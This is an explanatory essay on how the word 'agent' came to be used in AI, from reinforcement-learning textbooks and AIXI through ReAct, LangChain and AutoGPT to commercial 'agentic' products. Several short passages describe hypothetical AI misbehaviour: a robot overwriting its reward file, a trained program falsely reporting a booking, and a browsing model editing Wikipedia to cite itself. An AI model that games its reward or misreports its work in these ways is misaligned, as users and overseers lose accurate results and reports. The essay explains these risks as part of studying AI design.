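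Sutton and Barto treat a robot's body as part of the agent's environment. Their general rule is that "anything that cannot be changed arbitrarily by the agent" belongs to the environment. An agent can send any voltage to a motor but can't set the motor's speed arbitrarily, so the motor is part of the environment. So are the sensors and joints and, in an animal, the muscles and skeleton. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge, and an agent may know exactly how its environment works and still find the task difficult.

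One of their examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. A learner uses the battery level to decide whether the robot should search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or go home to recharge. An engineer could also train the same robot's arm by reinforcement learning, as they suggest for a pick-and-place robot. The machine would then contain two agents, each with a different environment.

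| | Learner that plans the robot's work | Learner that moves its arm |
|---|---|---|
| State | Battery high or low | Angles and speeds of the joints |
| Actions | Search, wait or recharge | Voltages for the motors |
| Reward | +1 per can, −3 if the battery runs out and someone has to rescue the robot | +1 per can placed in the bin, minus a little for jerky movement |
| Environment | Battery, arm, the arm's learner, the office | Motors, joints, cans, the planning learner |

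Sutton and Barto note that choosing the states, actions and rewards fixes the boundary between agent and environment. *Agents and Environments*, from a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, counts both a body and a controller as parts of an agent, so the whole can-collecting robot would be one agent. If the robot's gripper jammed, Poole and Mackworth would conclude that the agent had lost an ability, while Sutton and Barto would conclude that its environment had become harder, and examining the gripper couldn't settle which description is right.

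Sutton and Barto put the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside a robot's own computer, just as Russell and Norvig put the performance standard outside their learning agent. This boundary is a convention for drawing diagrams, and an engineer has to enforce it in the real system. If a can-collecting robot keeps its count of cans in a file that the agent's actions can overwrite, the agent may learn to change the file instead of looking for cans, because that earns more reward.

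### Agency as a matter of frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel, Barreto and colleagues extend this point from the boundary to agency itself. They borrow four conditions from the philosophers of biology Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't dictate. They call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

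They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world, depending on how she is using it. Similarly, in a learning program that uses a neural network, one can count every layer as part of the agent, or count only the last few and treat the earlier ones as sensors. The choice can change which policy is best.

Deciding whether a system is the source of its actions requires choosing which variables to include in a causal model, and one choice may reveal an agent where another reveals none. Goals are just as hard to identify, because an observer can describe a rock as wanting to roll downhill, as Dennett described a lectern as wanting to stay where it is. Observing more behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty, because a reward that is always zero makes every policy optimal and is therefore consistent with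 any behaviour. An observer needs some further principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness, to separate serious goals from silly ones.

Whether a program meets the last condition, adaptation, depends on which changes count. A flight program with a fixed policy buys at €140 and waits at €210, so it responds to its input. But it always does the same thing at the same fare, so one could call it unadaptive.

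Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of a frame, and a proof, to later work. The argument is more convincing for some conditions than for others. The can-collecting robot has several workable boundaries, and a researcher who reports its best policy has to specify which one she used, much as someone who reports a speed has to specify what it is relative to. But the dispute over adaptation may only be about what the word means, and almost any word can be disputed that way. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their examples establish. Some frames predict a system's behaviour much better than others, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest predictive power as one way to choose.

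Newell thought that if two people disagree about whether a program is an agent, one of them must be mistaken. Abel and colleagues think both may be right if they are using different frames. Once the two people agree on a frame, the question can have a definite answer.

### A number for an objective

Russell and Norvig's reflex vacuum cleaner follows a good rule but never receives a score. In reinforcement learning, the machine receives a score at every step and uses it to find a good rule. A learning vacuum cleaner could start by moving and sucking at random. If it received one point per clean square at each step, it would gradually learn to suck when its square is dirty, without anyone having written that rule. Russell and Norvig treated learning as one possible feature of an agent, but Sutton and Barto's definition of an agent requires it.

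The designer still has to choose the right score. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game. Even a reward for the right event can fail. Suppose a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise, with no discounting. Every escape has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward doesn't favor faster escapes. A reward of −1 per step does, because escaping in fewer steps then gives a higher return.

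Reinforcement learning rests on what Sutton and Barto call the *reward hypothesis*, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan include it among three assumptions they think the field has accepted too easily. They cite a proof by Michael Bowling and colleagues that a reward of the usual kind can capture a set of preferences only if the preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for expected utility, plus a fifth about time. One of the four is that a chooser can compare any two options. Someone who thinks there is no common scale for happiness and justice violates it, so no such reward can express her goal. Abel and colleagues don't propose abandoning rewards, but they want designers to know what they give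 up by using them.

Reinforcement learning did much to make "agent" an everyday word in AI, but Abel and colleagues also criticize the field for studying environments more carefully than agents. Any textbook defines a *Markov decision process*, the mathematical model of states, actions and rewards behind the loop. There is no equally standard model of the agent, and Abel and colleagues warn against treating a particular learning algorithm as one.

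### AIXI

One well-known proposal for how an agent should choose its actions is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and developed in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). It combines Russell and Norvig's rational agent with the reinforcement learner's problem of collecting reward in an unknown world.

AIXI considers every computer program q that could be generating its observations and rewards. It discards any program that conflicts with what it has seen so far and gives each of the rest a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Short programs, which stand for simple explanations, therefore count for more. It then selects

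argmax over a of Σ over q of 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(q, a)

V(q, a) is the total reward that AIXI would collect, up to some fixed horizon, in the world described by q if it took action a now and kept choosing actions the same way.

Suppose only two programs fit the fares so far, and one is two bits shorter than the other. The shorter program gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 when scaled to sum to 1. If the shorter program is correct, the fare will drop and waiting will earn 60. If the longer one is correct, the flight will sell out and waiting will earn nothing. The expected reward for waiting is 0.8 × 60 = 48, against 40 for buying now, so AIXI waits. If the flight then sells out, AIXI discards the shorter program. AIXI learns only by discarding programs that don't fit what it observes, and it needs no separate training rule.

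Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the whole calculation. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and three colleagues built a rough approximation that learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a cut-down Pac-Man from experience alone. In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter described a gap in AIXI as a definition of ideal behaviour. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In some languages, the shortest programs might describe worlds where any departure from some pointless routine leads to zero reward forever, and AIXI might then never depart from it.

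AIXI assumes a complete separation between the agent and its environment. It considers only computable programs as descriptions of its environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so none of those programs can describe a world that contains AIXI's own calculation. A real cleaning robot's computer is part of the office it cleans, where someone can unplug or damage it.

### From the Atari player to Gato

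In December 2013 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London AI company, posted *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network to play seven 1970s and 1980s video games from the images on the screen. They called it a "deep learning model" in the abstract, but an "artificial agent" in the abstract of a longer version that *Nature* published in 2015.

The network took in the four most recent frames and estimated the return from each joystick action. A few lines of ordinary code usually picked the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picked one at random. A variant of the temporal-difference rule then adjusted the network. On more than half of 49 games, the program reached over 75% of a professional games tester's score. It scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must make a long sequence of moves before earning any points.

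Mnih and colleagues set the reward at +1 for any gain in score and −1 for any loss, regardless of size, so that one set of training parameters would work for every game. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a 200-point ghost therefore earned the program the same reward as a 10-point pellet.

In Mnih and colleagues' work, "the agent" could mean either the learning method or a trained network. They used the same method and network design for all 49 games but trained a new network for each, so there was either one agent that learned 49 games or 49 agents that could each play one. Researchers came to use the word in both ways, and also for a network whose training had stopped. That last use fits the textbook loop poorly, since such a network no longer learns from the rewards it collects. Abel and colleagues object to the habit behind it of treating learning as a search that ends once the program finds a solution.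 They would like researchers to also study agents that keep adapting.

In May 2022 Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind published *A Generalist Agent*, which describes a network called Gato. Gato used a single set of about 1.2 billion learned parameters to play Atari games, caption images, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The team trained it on 604 control tasks, and in simulation it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Its conversation was often superficial or wrong.

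Reed and colleagues trained Gato as one trains a language model, not by having it collect reward. They turned images, text, joint angles and button presses into one long sequence of numbers, and the network learned to predict what came next. Much of the data came from other programs that had learned their tasks by reinforcement learning, and for some tasks the researchers kept only the episodes in which those programs had done well. Reward therefore affected which episodes Gato learned from, but it was not included in the training sequences. To show Gato which task to perform, the researchers could begin the sequence with part of a demonstration.

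Sutton and Barto define an agent as something that learns from interaction and tries to increase its reward. Gato copied recorded behaviour and stopped learning when its training ended. But it had a policy, meaning that it turned observations into actions, and by 2022 that was enough to be called an agent. Researchers have since applied the notation for policies to language models. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya, 2026) writes the behaviour of a model that calls software tools as a policy, π.

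## How did language models with tools come to be called agents?

In December 2021, five months before DeepMind published Gato, researchers at OpenAI connected the language model GPT-3 to a web browser but did not call the result an agent (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). A language model is a neural network that continues a text one small piece at a time. The researchers gave GPT-3 a question and a written summary of the browser's screen, and the model replied with a command, such as to run a search, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. An ordinary program carried out the command, wrote a new summary and called the model again. Browsing ended when the model issued a stop command, used up its allowed actions or reached the limit on quoted text. The model then wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted.

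Nakano and colleagues took most of their vocabulary from reinforcement learning. They called the browser the "environment" and the commands "actions", and they sometimes called the trained network a "policy". But they wrote "model" where Sutton and Barto would have written "agent", although one paper they cited was called *Boosting search engines with interactive agents*.

In May 2022, the Israeli company AI21 Labs proposed another way to connect a language model to tools. In *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), a "router" sends each question to one of several "experts", such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. The hardest part of routing is extracting the right numbers from an ordinary sentence. After training only on one-digit sums, the router passed sums of up to nine digits to the calculator without a mistake, whereas GPT-3, without a calculator, got about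 a quarter of four-digit additions right. Yoav Shoham, who had invented agent-oriented programming in the 1990s, was one of the paper's authors, but the paper did not call any part of the system an "agent".

### ReAct

The word arrived with a method called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", in October 2022. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, began their description with "an agent interacting with an environment". At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ according to a policy

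π(aₜ | cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

This is reinforcement learning's notation with two changes. First, the policy depends on the *context* cₜ, a record of everything so far, instead of a state, as in Sutton and Barto. In this it resembles Russell and Norvig's agent function, which also maps whole histories to actions. Second, the set-up contains no reward.

Yao and colleagues then expanded the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. An action from L is a *thought*. It has no effect on the environment and produces no observation, but it is added to the context, where it can influence later actions. For example, a flight-booking program might write that the 6.15 is the only flight under the price limit before it tries to book it.

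The researchers put a few examples in the prompt of the main model they tested, Google's PaLM, instead of training it. Each example showed how a person had solved a similar problem through thoughts, actions and observations, and the model continued the pattern. For questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles, the model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it, or finish with an answer.

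Yao and colleagues had a practical reason to write about agents. Researchers had already used imitation and reinforcement learning to train agents on two of their four tests, a text game about household chores and a simulated online shop. Those agents had learned from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. With one or two examples in its prompt, ReAct beat their success rates by 34 percentage points in the game and 10 in the shop. Someone comparing a prompted language model with trained agents would naturally call both of them agents.

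The evidence that thoughts help was less consistent. On the Wikipedia questions, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for the same method without thoughts and 29.4% for a model that reasoned step by step without looking anything up. It sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the gains on tasks such as the household game to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the problem. Performance suffered when the examples used synonyms. If this criticism is right, ReAct's results are weaker evidence that language models can plan, but the criticism doesn't affect the design, which other developers were already copying.

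### From "chain" to "agent"

Most programmers met the word through LangChain, a software library that Harrison Chase started as a side project in autumn 2022. According to LangChain's own history, it launched on 24 October, less than three weeks after the ReAct paper appeared. The library offered "chains", fixed sequences of steps such as retrieving a document and then asking a model to summarise it. Chase and his contributors soon added a version of ReAct. In *Docs refactor* (2023), a 2 January revision of the library's manual, they explained that some applications need a chain that is not known in advance because it depends on the user's input. In these applications, "there is a “agent” which has access to a suite of tools" and can decide which tools to call.

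The quotation marks suggest that the word still felt borrowed. LangChain later wrote that its original one-line description of the library "predated the term “agent”". The term was already decades old in AI, and ReAct had used it that same month, but LangChain's claim is probably accurate about the developers it was writing for.

A copy of the manual on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, shows a run from the end of December 2022. The program searches for the weather in Pomfret and gets results for both Pomfret, Connecticut, and Pomfret, Maryland. It prints a thought that it now knows the weather, then a final answer that doesn't specify which Pomfret. The run follows ReAct's format. LangChain's code also included an "Agent for the MRKL chain", so within eight months other developers were calling Shoham and his colleagues' router an agent.

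Researchers were slower to adopt the word. In February 2023 Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained a model at Meta to insert calls to a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools into its own text. They had a language model insert possible calls into ordinary documents and kept a call only if seeing its result made the next words easier to predict. A question about the length of the Nile easily met this test when placed just before the words "6,853 kilometers". A call that divided 85 by 23 in the phrase "85 patients (23%)" made prediction slightly worse. Schick and colleagues wrote that the model "autonomously decides" which tool to call, but they called it a model rather than an agent. It could not feed one tool's result into another, and they allowed it only one call per input so that it wouldn't get stuck calling tools.

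A month later, two hobby projects made such loops famous. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released AutoGPT at the end of March 2023 to try to make OpenAI's new GPT-4 "fully autonomous". The user typed a name, a role and up to five goals, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next command. By default, it waited for the user to approve each command, but the user could turn this off. In the early prompt, "agents" were the helpers that AutoGPT could start and delegate simple tasks to, while the whole program was "an AI".

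Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist, called his program a "task-driven autonomous agent" and published a short version, little more than a hundred lines long, as BabyAGI. It contained an execution agent that did the next task on a list, a task creation agent that added tasks and a prioritisation agent that reordered them. Each was a function that sent one prompt to a language model. So Nakajima used "agent" both for the whole system, as Newell did, and for its parts, as Minsky did. BabyAGI could not browse the web or run programs, so most of its tasks produced only text.

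On 13 June 2023 OpenAI built the same pattern into its commercial interface, under the name *function calling*. A developer could describe functions to the model, such as one that books a flight, and the model would return a function's name and arguments in a fixed format when a request called for it. Developers no longer had to search free text for a command that might be misspelled. OpenAI advised developers to ask users for confirmation before sending an email or making a purchase.

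Ten days later Lilian Weng, a researcher at OpenAI, published the essay *LLM Powered Autonomous Agents*. She wrote that the language model "functions as the agent's brain" and that planning, memory and tool use complete the system. Her essay treated ReAct, MRKL, Toolformer, AutoGPT and function calling as one subject. In September, *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) discussed elevating language models "to the status of agents". It also described the model as the agent's brain, and it took its definition of an agent from the textbooks.

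Surveys like these applied the word to systems that hadn't been presented as agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) lists Toolformer beside ReAct as a milestone of agentic AI, although Toolformer had no loop and its own paper didn't call it an agent.

### Characters

Another group of researchers called language models agents for a different reason, which came from earlier work on characters for interactive stories. Joseph Bates's group at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to build such characters in the early 1990s. In *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994), Bates borrowed an idea from Disney's animators, that a believable character gives "the illusion of life". A believable agent did not have to be clever or useful, but the audience had to care what happened to it.

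For years, simulated characters followed rules that designers wrote by hand, and they could do nothing the designers had not foreseen. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) replaced the rules with the model behind ChatGPT. They put 25 characters in a small simulated town and wrote a paragraph about each one's job and relationships. When they told one character that she wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party, she and others spread the invitation over two simulated days, and some of them turned up together at the right time.

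The program kept a diary in plain English for each character, far too long to fit in a prompt. To decide what a character would do next, it scored each entry on how recent, important and relevant to the moment it was, and gave the model the entries with the highest totals. Suppose the party's host is choosing whom to invite. An old entry about a customer who loves parties might score 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.6, and an entry about wiping the counter a minute ago might score 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the entry about the customer ranks higher. From time to time, the model also drew general conclusions from the diary, which the program added as new entries.

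Park and colleagues wrote in a footnote that the characters' behaviour was like that of animated Disney characters and did "not imply genuine agency". They claimed only that people would find the behaviour believable, and tested this by interviewing the characters and comparing versions with parts of the memory system removed. Weng nevertheless used the town as a case study alongside AutoGPT. Both programs repeatedly call a model and feed the results back, but a character in the town has no principal, while AutoGPT was supposed to get things done for its user.

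### The loop

A basic program of the ReAct type, written with function calling, fits in a few lines:

```
context = instructions + goal + descriptions of tools
repeat up to 20 times:
    output = model(context)
    add output to context
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output
    result = run(tool call)
    add result to context
return "step limit reached"
```

Suppose a traveller tells a program that she wants to be in Lisbon before noon on Friday for less than €150. The program has one tool that searches for flights and another that books them with her card. A run might take four turns.

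| Turn | Model's output | Tool call | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It needs Friday's fares | Search for flights to Lisbon | 6.15 at €140, 8.30 at €210, 14.00 at €95, and a connection through Madrid at €145 that arrives at 11.20 |
| 2 | The 6.15 is the cheapest flight that arrives in time | Book the 6.15 | Error: sold out |
| 3 | The connection through Madrid also meets both conditions | Book the connection | Confirmation number |
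| 4 | A message telling the traveller what it has booked | None | None, so the loop ends |

The model produces only text. The surrounding code, which engineers call the *harness*, turns some of that text into a search or a payment. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can respond to the error in turn 3 only because the harness has added the error to the context. If the harness left the error out, the model might keep trying to book the 6.15 until it reached the step limit.

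Programmers can use "agent" to mean the model, the harness or both together. In an early version of LangChain's documentation, the `Agent` class is responsible for "calling the language model and deciding the action", so the model is one component of the agent. Under Sutton and Barto's rule for separating an agent from its environment, the harness and the airline would both be part of the environment.

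A language model with tools keeps most of the reinforcement learner's loop. Tool results are the observations, tool calls are the actions, and the model with its prompt supplies the policy. There is no reward, at least while the program is running. When the booking succeeds in turn 3, the program receives a confirmation number as text, but nothing converts it into a score. The formal definition in the survey by Arunkumar and colleagues also omits reward, listing only states, observations, memory, tools and a policy.

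A language model with tools also doesn't learn while running the way a reinforcement learner does. A reinforcement learner that tried to book a sold-out flight would adjust its estimates and, over many trips, its behaviour. The language model's parameters don't change during a run. It does adapt within the run, because its context grows, but it starts the next run from the same place unless the harness has saved some notes.

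The goal is now a sentence in the prompt, so the traveller can ask for Porto instead, or add a request for a window seat, without retraining anything. Unlike a reward function, her sentence does not rank every outcome. It does not specify whether arriving at 12.05 for €60 would be better than not going, and the model has to fill such gaps from what it learned in training about how people use such sentences. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) asks whether "agent" is a misnomer for systems without goals of their own, and concludes that it depends largely on how demanding one's notion of agency is.

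### Fixing the word

By late 2024 companies were calling so many products "agents" that engineers tried to narrow the term. That December, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Building Effective Agents*. They distinguished *workflows*, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from *agents*, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. They called both "agentic systems" and advised developers to choose the simplest design that works, which is often neither a workflow nor an agent.

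If the flight program were a workflow, it would always search, discard flights that are too late or too expensive, and book the cheapest one left. If that flight sold out, the program would try another only if a programmer had written a step for it, whereas nobody wrote such a step for the four-turn run above. The workflow is cheaper and easier to test, while the agent can handle problems its programmers did not foresee.

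LangChain's manual had made nearly the same distinction two years earlier, between a predetermined chain and an unknown one. BabyAGI is mostly a workflow under Schluntz and Zhang's version, even though three of its functions have "agent" in their names, because its code always executes, creates and reorders tasks in that order. Many later systems fall between workflows and agents. Arunkumar and colleagues report a shift towards designs in which developers lay out the permitted steps and approvals, and the model makes only the local decisions.

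Simon Willison avoided the word "agent" for years because everyone he asked seemed to mean something different by it. He collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter and used Google's Gemini model to sort them into 13 groups. In September 2025 he decided that software developers, at least, had agreed on a meaning. *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025) proposed the definition "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

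He used "to achieve a goal" to mean that the loop has a stopping condition. He considered adding that a user sets the goal, but left this out because in some systems one model sets goals for another. His definition therefore doesn't require a principal, whereas Licklider and Taylor's OLIVER did. He didn't require long-term memory either, since a developer can supply it as another tool.

Franklin and Graesser required in 1996 that an agent run continuously, whereas an LLM agent is supposed to stop. Liu and colleagues include a defined stopping condition among their six properties of an agentic system. But having a stopping condition is much less than having a goal. The flight program stops when the model produces an output with no tool call, even if that output wrongly states that a ticket has been booked.

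Willison based his claim of agreement on his own conversations with people who build such software, and he warned that people outside this group still compare agents to travel agents or hope to replace employees with them. He called OpenAI the biggest source of confusion because it used the word in several incompatible ways. Bent argued in the same year that the term had become too diluted to be useful. Both could be right, since Willison was describing how one trade uses the word and Bent was describing its use across the whole field.

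Willison ended with a joke that the developer Josh Bickett had posted in November 2023. In it, a simpleton and a sage both define an agent as "An LLM in a loop with an objective". Between them, a weeping man of average intelligence points to a complicated diagram with a critic, a learning element and a problem generator, which are parts of Russell and Norvig's learning agent.

### Reward comes back

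In 2025 developers began to train language models on whole runs of the tool loop, using feedback from a kind of critic. OpenAI announced in February that it had used reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks to train *deep research*, a product that browses the web and writes reports. It said the model had learned through this training to carry out multi-step searches and to backtrack when necessary.

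Nakano and colleagues had tried reinforcement learning with WebGPT. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. They then trained a second model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and used its prediction as a reward at the end of each run. This helped only a little, as people preferred the resulting answers to those of the imitation-trained model 58% of the time. The figure rose to 68% when the imitation-trained model instead wrote 64 answers and the researchers kept the one with the highest predicted score, so they left reinforcement learning out of their best system.

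The gains were larger by 2025. In *DeepSWE* (2025), Michael Luo, Naman Jain and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open language model, tools to search code, edit files and run commands, and trained it on about 4,500 real programming problems. A run earned a reward of 1 if the finished code passed a set of tests within a time limit, and 0 otherwise. After 200 rounds of training, the model solved 42% of the problems on a separate benchmark, up from 23%.

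Methods of this kind usually compare several attempts at the same task. Suppose the flight program makes eight attempts at a practice booking and two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each successful run scores 0.75 above average and each failure 0.25 below. Training makes the outputs from successful runs more likely and those from failed runs less likely. This scoring is crude because every turn in a run gets the same score. If a successful run included three wasted turns on a sold-out flight, those turns get the same 0.75 as the booking.

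The developer also has to specify which words in the record of a run belong to the agent, because the record mixes text the model wrote with text the tools returned. Only the model's own text should count as its behaviour, so Sutton and Barto's boundary between agent and environment now runs through the record itself. Bowen Jin and colleagues, who trained models to use a search engine in *Search-R1* (2025), excluded the retrieved passages when updating the model and found that training worked better.

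During training, these models are reinforcement-learning agents in Sutton and Barto's sense. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that with language-model agents, the designer's effort shifts from training policies to writing prompts and connecting tools. That describes AutoGPT well, but it does not fit models whose developers train the policy on tool tasks.

The older meaning comes back only in part, because the model usually stops receiving a reward once the developer releases it. The traveller's copy of the program follows her instruction with fixed parameters and no score, much as a trained Atari network keeps playing after training ends. But its behaviour still depends partly on a reward that someone else designed. If the practice bookings were scored only by whether a confirmation number appeared, training would have favoured booking some flight over reporting that none was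 suitable, and the program might still tend to do so when she asks for something that isn't available. Nakano and colleagues described a worse possibility in 2021. A model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a source for its own answer, and if it did this by chance during training, reinforcement learning would probably make it more likely to do it again.

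## What do companies and public bodies mean by "agentic"?

By 2025, companies were selling language models equipped with tools as "agentic AI". Computer scientists had seldom used that adjective before, but psychologists had used it for decades, with conflicting meanings.

Merriam-Webster derives "agentic" from the noun "agent" and the suffix *-ic*. The Oxford English Dictionary cites an early use by the psychologist David Bakan in 1966, according to Kaur's March 2026 CNN article, *In the AI industry, 'agentic' takes on a life of its own*. In *The Duality of Human Existence*, Bakan contrasted agency, the tendency to assert and protect oneself, with communion, the tendency to join with others.

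Stanley Milgram used "agentic" in nearly the opposite sense. In the early 1960s he told volunteers at Yale to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks, and many obeyed to the end. In *Obedience to Authority* (1974), he attributed their obedience to an "agentic state". The forum post *the word agent is ambiguous* quotes his description of a person who becomes "the instrument for carrying out another person's wishes" and no longer feels responsible.

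Albert Bandura used "agentic" to mean self-directed. In *Social Foundations of Thought and Action* (1986), he described people as acting intentionally and exerting control over their surroundings. He later wrote about "proxy agency", which people exercise by getting others to act for them. A traveller who has a program book her flight is agentic in Bandura's sense, while the program is closer to Milgram's obedient volunteer.

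Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, instead traces "agentic" to the social psychologists "Richard H. Goffman and Susan Fiske" in the 1970s, without citing a work by either, and then credits Bandura with introducing it in the context of human agency. Bakan used the word before any of them. Fiske finished her doctorate in 1978, four years after Milgram's book, and the famous Goffman of the period was Erving, a sociologist. Botti's claim that Bandura popularised the word is better supported.

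Writers applied "agentic" to machines before the current boom. In *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, O'Toole (2023) cites uses of the word in a 2010 article on robot performers and a 2016 paper on the limits of verifying "agentic behavior" in AI. The Oxford dictionary still had no entry for it in June 2023. Dictionary.com now lists the AI sense first, before the sense describing a person who sets her own goals. The human sense is also popular, and Kaur reports that interviewers for AI jobs ask candidates whether they are "agentic" or "mimetic".

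### A matter of degree

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online learning company Coursera, did much to spread the adjective in 2024. That spring he promoted what he called agentic workflows, in which a developer has a language model outline an essay, look things up, draft, criticise the draft and revise it, rather than write the finished essay in one go. He reported that on a set of short programming tasks, GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% and the newer GPT-4 solved 67.0% when each answered in one go. With an agentic workflow, GPT-3.5 solved up to 95.1%, a larger gain than came from switching to GPT-4.

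In June 2024 Ng argued that developers were wasting effort on deciding which systems were true agents. In a post that Bent quotes, he wrote that a model prompted once clearly isn't an agent, and that a program that plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is. He saw "a gray zone" between them. Using the noun means deciding yes or no for every system in that zone, whereas the adjective allows for degrees. A program that lists flights, one that follows a fixed booking procedure and one that works out an alternative when a flight is sold out can all be agentic to different extents.

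In 2023, two papers proposed criteria for judging how agentic a system is. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Alan Chan and colleagues asked to what extent a system can achieve a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world, how strongly it acts as if it had an objective, and how far ahead it plans. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI used the complexity of the goal, the complexity of the environment, adaptability, and independence from supervision. Both sets of criteria are useful, but neither produces a single ranking. For example, a program that buys a ticket without asking affects the world directly but plans very little, while one that drafts a year's itinerary for a person to approve plans far ahead but affects the world less directly. Neither paper provides a way to decide which is more agentic.

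Bent also reports a proposal by Richard Whitt, of the advocacy group GLIA Foundation, to measure "agenticity", the ability to achieve complex goals with little supervision, separately from "agentiality", the degree to which the system has authority to represent its user. The program that steers a traveller towards the airline with the highest commission may have high agenticity but hardly any agentiality. Whitt's is the only graded scheme here that gives the representative sense its own scale.

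### What the companies call an agent

Google describes AI agents as software that can "pursue goals and complete tasks on behalf of users" (quoted in LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026, *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*). The description also mentions reasoning, planning, memory and a level of autonomy. It combines both old meanings of "agent", pursuing goals and acting for somebody else. According to Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?*, Antonio Gulli, who works at Google, defines an agent as a system designed to perceive its environment and act to achieve a specific goal. His definition doesn't mention a user and is close to Russell and Norvig's.

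Amazon's cloud division tells customers that people set the goals and an agent chooses the actions. Its vice president for agentic AI, Swami Sivasubramanian, told TRT World in 2025 that a chatbot would offer ideas and "then be done", whereas an agentic system breaks a high-level goal into steps and carries them out. Microsoft defines agents much more broadly. In October 2024 it called them the new apps of an AI-powered world and said they range from simple prompt-and-response programs to fully autonomous ones.

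Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, has described AI agents as systems that understand and respond to customers' inquiries without human intervention. Customer-service employees who answer the phone were already called "agents", and the product takes its name from the job it is meant to do.

OpenAI has used the word "agent" inconsistently. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had an internal five-level scale of progress towards human-level AI. The third level was "agents", which could spend several days acting for a user. In March 2025 OpenAI publicly described agents as systems that independently accomplish tasks on behalf of users. In its developer documentation that month, it described an agent as a language model with instructions and tools. One example in the accompanying software kit is a "Spanish agent", which consists of a model and an instruction to speak only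 Spanish. In a guide published weeks later, OpenAI said that simple chatbots are not agents. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, a product that operates a web browser and other tools on a virtual computer.

These differences matter to a buyer. Suppose an airline's website has a program that only answers questions from the airline's written policy, such as whether a passenger may bring a cello. The program fits Salesforce's description of an agent and the simple end of Microsoft's range. A developer could build it as an "agent" with OpenAI's software kit, but it would not qualify as one under OpenAI's guide or Sivasubramanian's description. Thomas Dietterich, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, complained to TRT World that some companies use "agentic" for anything a computer might do, "including just looking things up on the web".

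### Agent washing

In June 2025 the research and advisory firm Gartner gave the name *agent washing* to the rebranding of chatbots, assistants and older automation software as agents without much new capability. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies selling agentic AI were genuine.

Gartner's figure of 130 is an undocumented expert judgement. Its announcement did not include the list of companies, the tests they had to pass or the number examined. Without that number, the figure can't be converted into a share, since 130 is 6.5% of 2,000 companies but 2.6% of 5,000. The announcement also described a poll in which 3,412 attendees of a Gartner webinar reported how much their organisations were investing in agentic AI, but they were not asked which products were real.

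Gartner also has a commercial interest in the subject. It earns most of its revenue from research subscriptions, and buyers who can't tell real agents from relabelled chatbots have a reason to subscribe. Its customers also include technology vendors. In the same announcement, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 and that a third of business software would include agentic AI by 2028. Neither its commercial interest nor its mixed predictions show that the estimate is wrong, and vendors' varied definitions make relabelling plausible.

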